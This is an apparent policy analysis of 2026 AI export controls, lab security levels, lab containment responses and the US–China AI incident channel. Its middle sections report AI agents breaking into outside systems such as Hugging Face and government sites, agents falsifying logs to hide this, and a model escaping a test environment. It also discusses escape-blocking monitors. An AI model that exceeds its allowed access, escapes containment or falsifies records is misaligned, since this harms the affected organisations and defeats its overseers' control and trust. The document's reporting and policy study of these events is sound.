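Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report where processors are, and the US government can audit the results. Nvidia also signalled that it might support limits on exports to American adversaries. It has since created two positions, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

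Nvidia is unlikely to have developed the tracking software in a month, so the scandal probably changed its willingness to impose tracking more than its ability to do so. Congress was also considering a bill to make tracking compulsory, and by acting first Nvidia could hope for a milder law or at least an easier hearing. The scandal made such a law more likely, so these motives are hard to separate from it.

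Tracking addresses diversion more directly than the remote-access rule does, but the announcement covered only some foreign cloud providers. A smuggler might also remove the software or disconnect the chips. Nvidia would then stop receiving reports from those chips, which would at least give it a reason to investigate.

### The four bills in Congress

Four bills would put parts of this policy into law or take them further.

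| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China, and restricts remote access to advanced chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track exported AI chips or check where they are | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then applies US controls abroad | Leaders agreed to add it, with softer limits on servicing machines |
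| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department require licences for renting computing power | Passed the House, but is not among the three bills cleared for the defence bill |

Eastland's account of the agreement relies on unnamed sources, who said Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, just before he opened the hearing with Huang. None of the bills had become law. The White House could still seek changes, and both houses still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

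Lau and colleagues describe the AI Overwatch Act's ban as permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. Either way, the administration already blocks sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the ban's main effect would be to make it harder for this or a later president to allow them. A ban on Blackwell-level chips would not by itself cover the H200, which is a generation older.

These bills predate the scandal. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that a House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, nine months before the Times story. A member had introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. But many popular bills never reach a final vote, and the scandal seems to have helped these bills reach one.

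In 2025 Senator Jim Banks tried to add the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators took it out. In 2026 the three new bills reached the same stage almost unchanged. The newly elected members would not take their seats until January, so their votes cannot explain the difference. Chinese progress and the distillation accusations may have contributed, but the scandal had also damaged the credibility of Nvidia, which led the opposition. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act.

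### The case against tighter controls

Jensen Huang argues that if the United States banned all chip sales to China, China would improve its own chips faster and the United States would lose the influence it gains when Chinese developers use American technology. He accepts that national security requires "boundaries" and that some sales should not be allowed. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compares the strategy of gaining influence through chip sales to that of a drug dealer, who gains power over customers once they are hooked.

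Amodei replies that China cannot become addicted in this way because it is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does. That will take many years, and American chips would give China's AI developers a large boost in the meantime. Both men have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia would gain a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

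Beijing's restrictions on buying the H200 are evidence for Amodei's view. China limited its dependence on Nvidia even when Washington had approved the sales, so permission to buy is not enough to keep it dependent. But Chinese companies still rent American chips abroad, and some apparently buy smuggled ones, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet an adequate substitute. The restrictions and the continued demand are compatible if the Chinese government cares more about independence than its AI companies do.

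The approved sales could have given China more computing power than Huawei's whole output for 2026, even by the Institute for Progress's highest estimate. By TPP alone, 880,000 H200s would equal about 260,000 of Nvidia's B300s. The comparison is rough, because some of the approved chips were AMD's and TPP leaves out differences in memory.

This calculation is of little use for judging the long run. If the next two or three years decide the contest, withholding that much compute matters more than anything Huawei might achieve later. If it lasts a decade or more, Huang's warning about Chinese competitors matters more. That warning is hard to test, because China was trying to replace American chips even while it could buy some of them. A better test would compare Chinese chip production under tight and loose controls, but US policy has changed too often for the effect of either to be clear.

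The loss of influence could extend beyond China. Buyers in the five newly restricted countries may look for suppliers with looser checks, as satellite buyers did after 1999, but Huawei has few chips to offer them now. Malaysia's government has said that it welcomes investment in data centres but will not let companies use the country to evade export controls. The effects on allies are more immediate. Holland & Knight expects disruption for Israeli chip designers, who cannot qualify for one of the rule's exemptions, and the Dutch company ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Controls on chipmaking equipment, which China finds hardest to replace, depend on such allies' cooperation, so a rule that harms them too much could weaken those controls.

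## What incidents have done to security spending at the laboratories

Chip controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, but the ease of stealing it depends on the laboratory that built it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI put more staff and compute into security and halted some of their work. They did so because their models had become more capable or because AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and neither gave a theft as the reason.

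### RAND's five security levels

Laboratory security is usually measured on the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, a laboratory also needs several independent layers of defence, so that the weights stay safe if one fails.

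| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

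The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. A laboratory at SL3 therefore has no reliable protection against routine Chinese espionage, and one at SL4 could still lose its model weights if Beijing made stealing them a priority.

RAND describes the delays and inconvenience the levels would cause but does not estimate their cost in money. At SL4, a laboratory has to close off enough routes to the weights that its staff can check the remaining ones thoroughly, often by hand. This slows everyday work much more than the lower levels do and may require changes to data centres. At SL5, the laboratory keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve users. Some of these measures could take years. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national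 security community to reach it.

The experts disagreed most about the top levels, where the costs are highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. A company deciding whether to pay for SL4 or SL5 therefore cannot be sure how much protection it would get.

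Even perfect security for model weights would not protect research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for know-how, because an employee can pass on a valuable method in a short conversation. Securing the weights also would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who took design files from Google.

### Where the laboratories stand

The most specific public estimate of the laboratories' security is one person's impression. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said she thought most frontier laboratories were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years.

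Anthropic's own documents suggest a similar position a year later. In spring 2026 the company was still reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held model weights, and RAND considers tight access limits central to SL3. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but adds that the company cannot guarantee how well its defences will work in future. "Most" presumably excludes the best state hackers. Anthropic is therefore probably at about SL3, with some SL4 measures.

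The roadmap also shows that SL5 is far away. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had given less attention to the accompanying physical security. It aims to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027, but thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year. It expects to have met most of its goals by the start of the year, but if the list takes until July, the model most worth stealing could exist before the defences are ready.

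Laboratories cannot simply copy the government's methods for guarding secrets. Thiergart argues that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs many foreigners, and that dividing researchers into sealed groups would reduce productivity too much. She also considers it an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could still run its models for users. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed requirements, also calls for rules designed to preserve productivity.

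### Why a company may spend too little

A company bears the whole cost of delaying its research, but only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a security programme would cost a laboratory $1 billion a year, mostly through delay, and would cut the yearly chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the programme would save it an average of $400 million a year, too little to justify the programme commercially. If the theft would also cost the government and other American companies $8 billion, the programme would save an average of $2 billion a year overall, twice its cost.

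These amounts are invented, but the company's share of the loss could well be small, because a Chinese thief short of chips would struggle to win its customers. The US government would face a better-equipped rival, and other American laboratories would lose part of their lead over China through no fault of their own. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) therefore argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should take responsibility for laboratory security instead of leaving it to companies as a business decision.

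One company's security effort also achieves little unless its competitors match it. If three laboratories have similar models and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, China has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one of the models. Making one laboratory perfectly secure only lowers that chance to 36 per cent. This is a reason for a common standard or public money. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to laboratories that reach a high security level.

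Companies have a commercial reason to guard weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, so they will not neglect security altogether. They also have more reason to prevent break-ins by their own agents than the theft example suggests. A theft and the weakness that allowed it can stay secret for years. But when an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may go public, and the company that ran the agent gets the blame. Companies will therefore probably react faster to a break-in by an agent than to the risk of theft.

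### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Some security measures both protect a model from theft and contain it, meaning they keep it away from systems it should not touch. If a computing cluster blocks outgoing traffic, a thief cannot easily send the weights out and an agent cannot easily reach the internet. But a sealed test environment does not prevent theft by an employee who has permission to handle the weights.

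| Measure | Date | Reason the company gave | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers | April | More capable models, more internal use of agents | Both |
| OpenAI halts some use of its models in research | After the July break-in | The break-in | Containment |
| OpenAI strengthens protection of Astra's weights | 7 August | Astra's hacking ability | Theft |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The break-in and Astra's ability | Containment |
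| Anthropic pauses some tests and training | Reported 31 August | Break-ins by its own models | Containment |

Anthropic's largest known shift of staff came before the July incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team decided in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to security and safeguards. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

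If each of those engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would have cost about $38 million. That is about a fifth of the nearly $200 million Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model. The delay to new products may well have cost Anthropic more than the engineers' time.

Anthropic published this account after the incidents, when it had an interest in showing that it had acted early. But a 5 May entry in its roadmap supports the account. The entry shows that Anthropic postponed the isolated-network project from May to September so that the same people could work on more immediate security improvements.

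The April effort did not prevent the break-ins, because it largely overlooked tests run by outside organisations. A letter from Rep. Casar's office points out that the first incident happened in April and that Anthropic missed it for about three months. The company began checking its records on 23 July, clearly in response to OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier. It then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It resumed most of this work after adding a monitor that can block an agent's attempt to escape.

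OpenAI's changes are harder to attribute to a single cause. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. That was plainly a response to the incident. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company introduced the stricter rules of 7 August because it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights and halted any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules.

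Astra had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had published its framework in 2023, so the threshold was a separate reason to act. The incident may have made OpenAI quicker to apply it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the threshold as reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August.

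OpenAI wrote that the new rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitored all model activity would have about 17 per cent less compute for other work. Aschenbrenner was willing to accept a 10 per cent slowdown in exchange for security, but a 17 per cent cut in compute does not slow research by 17 per cent. The two-week pause was short compared with a US lead of six to eight months, and other American companies could keep working during it.

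### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Less than two months before it moved the engineers, Anthropic loosened its safety policy. The company first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its *Transparency Hub*, and had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

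Anthropic continued to act on safeguards after dropping the pledge, spending heavily on security in April and pausing some work in August. But the August pauses covered particular tests and training environments, whereas the pledge had covered development as a whole. The company now decides case by case how much work to stop, taking its competitors' progress into account.

The new condition, that Anthropic have a lead before it pauses, would matter most after a theft. If a competitor obtained Anthropic's best model, the theft would show that the safeguards had failed, but it would also eliminate the lead. The old pledge would have required a pause in that situation, and the new policy would not. Anthropic says it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which would remove the fear of being overtaken by companies that took part.

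### What the government requires

The strongest federal rule on guarding model weights predates the incidents of 2026. *CMMC For AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make the framework binding on contractors. The framework will cover model weights and source code. It could influence the wider market, but it does not directly cover a model that a laboratory never sells to the military.

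Other measures were voluntary or still proposals. *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It also reports that Illinois became the first state to pass a requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models.

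After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting duties and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

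Legal pressure explains little of the spending in 2026. Anthropic moved its engineers before the June order, and neither company cited a law as the reason for its changes. The companies may have hoped to head off stricter laws, but the timing fits other causes better. They added most of the new protection against theft because their models had become more capable, and most of the new containment because of the break-ins. There is no comparable evidence of how a laboratory would react to losing its best model.

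The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, also deals mainly with containment. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models and stops them from hacking, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees the whole system. The summer's break-ins probably influenced the wording on hacking, which fits them closely.

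The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under it. It also neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers the rules on independent assessment a giant loophole, though her own firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules. If each company can choose both its auditor and the test, a good result will be weak evidence that its weights are safe from a foreign state. The auditors could use RAND's levels as a common measure, but the companies would have to agree to this.

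## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the talks between Washington and Beijing

The break-ins that led OpenAI and Anthropic to spend more on containing their models also became a subject of talks between the United States and China. The two governments had already decided in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and the break-ins probably gave those talks their first practical task. On 20 September, about nine weeks after Hugging Face reported the first publicly known case, the United States proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Within a week they had agreed to set up a channel for doing so. By early December, they had announced no limits on how either country trains its models.

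### Whose systems the agents entered

| Agent or model | Whose systems | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI five days later |
| An OpenAI agent | Australia's Medicare data portal | The Australian government |
| OpenAI's agents | Several US government websites | OpenAI, in September |
| Anthropic's models, from April | Three organisations, with a fourth case disclosed in September | Anthropic |
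| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | A UK AISI test environment, which it broke out of | Researchers |

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* describes the later cases at the Australian portal and the US government sites. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote that Kimi K3 got out of its test environment but did not try to enter other companies' websites.

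None of the publicly identified victims was Chinese, and no Chinese company is known to have lost control of an agent that then broke into someone else's system. This is only weak evidence that Chinese agents are safer. American companies run the most capable agents, and they disclosed most of these cases themselves. A Chinese company might have kept a similar case quiet, or never noticed it. The summer's incidents were therefore mainly a warning to Beijing of what could happen to China.

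### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for slower development.

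Anthropic's step does not slow anyone down by itself. By Amodei's reasoning, American companies could slow down by at most six to eight months, the length of their lead. A longer slowdown would depend on his third step, and therefore on Beijing.

President Trump, by contrast, asked American companies not to slow down, so that the United States could keep its dominance over China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China did too. After the visit, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel is compatible with this position, because a government can warn its rival of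 an accident without slowing AI development.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA. She went further than Wang, who asked researchers to change course but, as far as VOA quotes him, did not ask for a pause.

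### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* connects this with fears about Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability.

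One of Anthropic's models had broken into an outside organisation in April, but nobody knew that yet. The first motive for the talks was therefore fear of what hackers and terrorists might do with a capable model, and fear of agents acting on their own came later.

The preparatory talks for the September summit began in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the alert system that day, that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept it, and that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion.

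Xi was in Washington from Wednesday to Friday of that week, and the White House announced the agreement late on Friday night. Five days is very fast for a new commitment between rivals, but the idea may have been older. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report, mentions earlier talks about how the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. It does not say when those talks took place.

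The American text is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's version. The two governments' texts match almost word for word, but they use different names for the technology.

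| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

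Trump uses "super intelligence" here to mean all AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese statements kept "artificial intelligence". A treaty restricting only superintelligence in the strategists' sense would need a different word or a careful definition.

The fact sheet says the two countries had "established" the dialogue but had only agreed to establish the channel. China's Commerce Ministry likewise said the dialogue had held its first session during the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November session as the first, but both governments called it the next one.

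The ministry also said that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue under the existing arrangement for trade talks. This helps because the two men meet often and report to their presidents. But it ties the dialogue to the state of trade relations, and neither man's department specialises in AI safety. If the trade truce broke down, the AI talks could lose both their meetings and their leaders.

The four questions used earlier to judge whether an incident caused a policy lead to different answers for the dialogue and the channel. The dialogue came before the publicly known break-ins, so they cannot have caused it. The channel came after them and fits them closely, because it is meant to pass on warnings of incidents. Bessent also cited agents that nobody can control as a possible subject for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak, but he cited the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state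 actors too, which was already a worry in May. The break-ins probably helped turn a general agreement to talk into a specific proposal, though the summit's fixed date would have pushed officials to produce something anyway.

### What the incident channel still lacks

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China "are establishing" a direct channel for prompt warnings, in the words of Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The leaders were due to move the plan closer to completion in Shenzhen the following week. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open, said who would answer it, or published a definition of an incident.

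Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be an obvious candidate on the American side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly. The channel may need both technical and presidential contacts, because technical experts could judge more easily whether an agent was out of control but would have less authority to calm a military crisis.

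Experts have suggested quite different definitions of an incident. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two definitions give these results when applied to known cases and to the theft of a model.

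| Case | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| US government websites | Yes, if an agent got in | Probably not |
| Australian portal | No, as it was in a third country | Probably not |
| Kimi K3's escape from a British test | No | No |
| Spies copy a frontier model's weights | No, unless they used an agent | Unclear |

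Under Chan's definition, the channel would probably have carried no warnings in the summer of 2026. Triolo's definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but the United States would then have had to tell China about an accident between two American companies. This could help Chinese developers avoid the same mistake but also reveal weaknesses in American security. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

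A definition based on access would avoid the weakness of the Chernobyl convention, which left a government to judge whether an accident could affect its neighbours. But no definition helps until the developer notices the break-in. Anthropic missed its first case for three months, and during that time nobody in Washington could have sent a warning.

For this reason, Triolo argues that each country first needs to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. In the United States, a federal requirement was still a proposal in October. The channel therefore depends on domestic laws that neither president mentioned when they announced it.

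It would be most valuable if an agent from one country entered sensitive infrastructure in the other, which has not happened yet. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, raises this case and sees no clear way for the agent's home country to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A phone call would help only if the other side believed the caller. A government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a runaway agent, and agents that falsify logs would make it harder for an innocent government to prove its story. To be believed, an innocent government might have to hand over records of the agent's instructions, which a company would be reluctant to release.

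A separate question is whether the channel should also cover deliberate acts. Sisson includes attacks that use AI among the possible incidents, and an investor quoted in The Straits Times asks whether a stolen model would count. A thief has no reason to report a theft, so the victim would use the channel to make accusations. A channel known for accusations might go unanswered, as the American defence secretary's call did after the balloon incident. Limiting the channel to accidents would make it more likely to be answered when one happens.

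### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

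The Chinese accounts are less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This could cover military decisions but does not mention them. The public evidence for a military understanding is therefore mainly one American official's account, given after a trip he was presenting as a success. Such an understanding is still plausible, because in 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding would extend that principle to other military decisions.

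The agreement's scope is unclear because Bessent described it in two ways. He referred once to "any military decisions" and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow an AI system to run a small operation alone, or to choose targets once a person had launched a large one. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved in the decision but may not be making it.

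Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, raises a similar concern. He told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under pressure to come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work or how anyone will monitor it. An outsider can't easily see whether a person or a program gave an order, so either government can make the promise without giving up much, and it would be hard to enforce.

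Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using. In this view, the two countries can agree on how to use AI in war while each tries to build the stronger system.

### Trump's two positions on rules

Trump made two statements in Shenzhen that are hard to reconcile. In his APEC speech he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed care. In an interview with Fox News on 19 November, he said he and Xi both favoured rules aimed at safety and planned to work together on "reasonable rules", according to *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* on the Dutch news site Nieuws.nl.

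The two positions are consistent if Trump objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and would accept light ones that he and Xi had agreed on themselves. The incident channel would qualify. A limit on training would be more difficult because it is meant to hold back at least some development, which "control or stifle" describes well. No text of the reasonable rules had appeared by early December, so the interview is better evidence that Trump is willing to keep talking than that an agreement is coming.

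### China's restrictions on its own models

China has meanwhile begun to restrict what its companies send abroad. In October its Commerce Ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The government could also limit the overseas use of large language models it considers "world-leading". Ding and Anderson report that several Chinese developers have since released models with weaker hacking abilities.

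| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before releasing the weights in August |
| Tencent | Removed some hacking functions from Hy4 before its release in November |
| Moonshot AI | Took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | Released its latest Qwen model without the weights |

Z.ai acted before the ministry published its draft, so the draft cannot explain everything the companies did. Alibaba also had a possible commercial motive, because customers must pay a company to use a model they cannot download. The later test on Firefox showed that Z.ai's review had not removed GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

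Beijing explains its policy in terms of safety. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, said in November that there was now broad agreement about AI's risks and opportunities, and that China intended to build security into AI development. The commission was also speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese embassy in Washington repeated that the two countries should prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control.

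Outside analysts also see a strategic motive. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hackers in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets that call for tighter export controls. Earlier in the year, Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, which also suggests that it wants to keep valuable AI technology at home. A safety motive and a strategic one would lead to the same rule, but a safety motive would also call for limits on such models inside China. How strictly Beijing treats domestic users should therefore show which motive matters more.

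The draft does not limit training. A Chinese laboratory could still build the most capable hacking model it can, as long as it does not export the model. The ban would also not affect models that are already public. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and nobody can take back the copies those hackers hold. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that removing hacking material from training data strikes a good balance between cost and effect, though no method eliminates the risk.

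Even so, the draft brings the two countries' policies closer in one respect. American companies already withhold their best hacking models from the public, and China may soon forbid its companies to export theirs. A joint rule against releasing the most dangerous models, like the nuclear suppliers' export rules, would then require each side to continue what it was already doing. The main obstacle is that the US government repealed its controls on model weights, giving up the legal tool it would need for such a rule.

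### How close the results come to a training limit

By early December 2026 the public results had barely reached the first step on the scale of limits, the incident channel.

| Limit | Result between the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, still being set up |
| Notification of training runs or releases | None |
| Shared testing | A plan to exchange testing methods |
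| Compute cap | None |
| Pause | None |

The plan in the third row comes from Bessent's speech of 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging methods demands much less than letting the other side test a model, because neither government has to reveal what its models can do. There was no public sign by early December that the exchange had begun.

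China's restrictions could make joint testing more important. American and British testers could examine Kimi K3 without Beijing's help because Moonshot AI had released its weights. If Chinese companies keep more weights to themselves, outsiders will still be able to query the models over the internet, but they will need Chinese cooperation to remove the safeguards and test how the models behave without them.

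The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armies use AI, and the Chinese draft concerns where companies may sell it. Neither would stop a developer from training a larger model. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to a pause. They halted some of their own work in the summer without any promise from a Chinese competitor, and soon resumed most of it.

### The United Nations

Beijing officially prefers wider rules. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the United Nations the main channel and the dialogue an "important pathway". China gives up little by taking this position while the United States rejects global regulation, and the position appeals to countries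 that do not want the two powers to decide everything between themselves.

The UN has little power to limit training. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments, but neither can bind a member state. Secretary-General António Guterres has urged Washington and Beijing to talk. In November 2026 he also called for a ban on the use and spread of autonomous weapons, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

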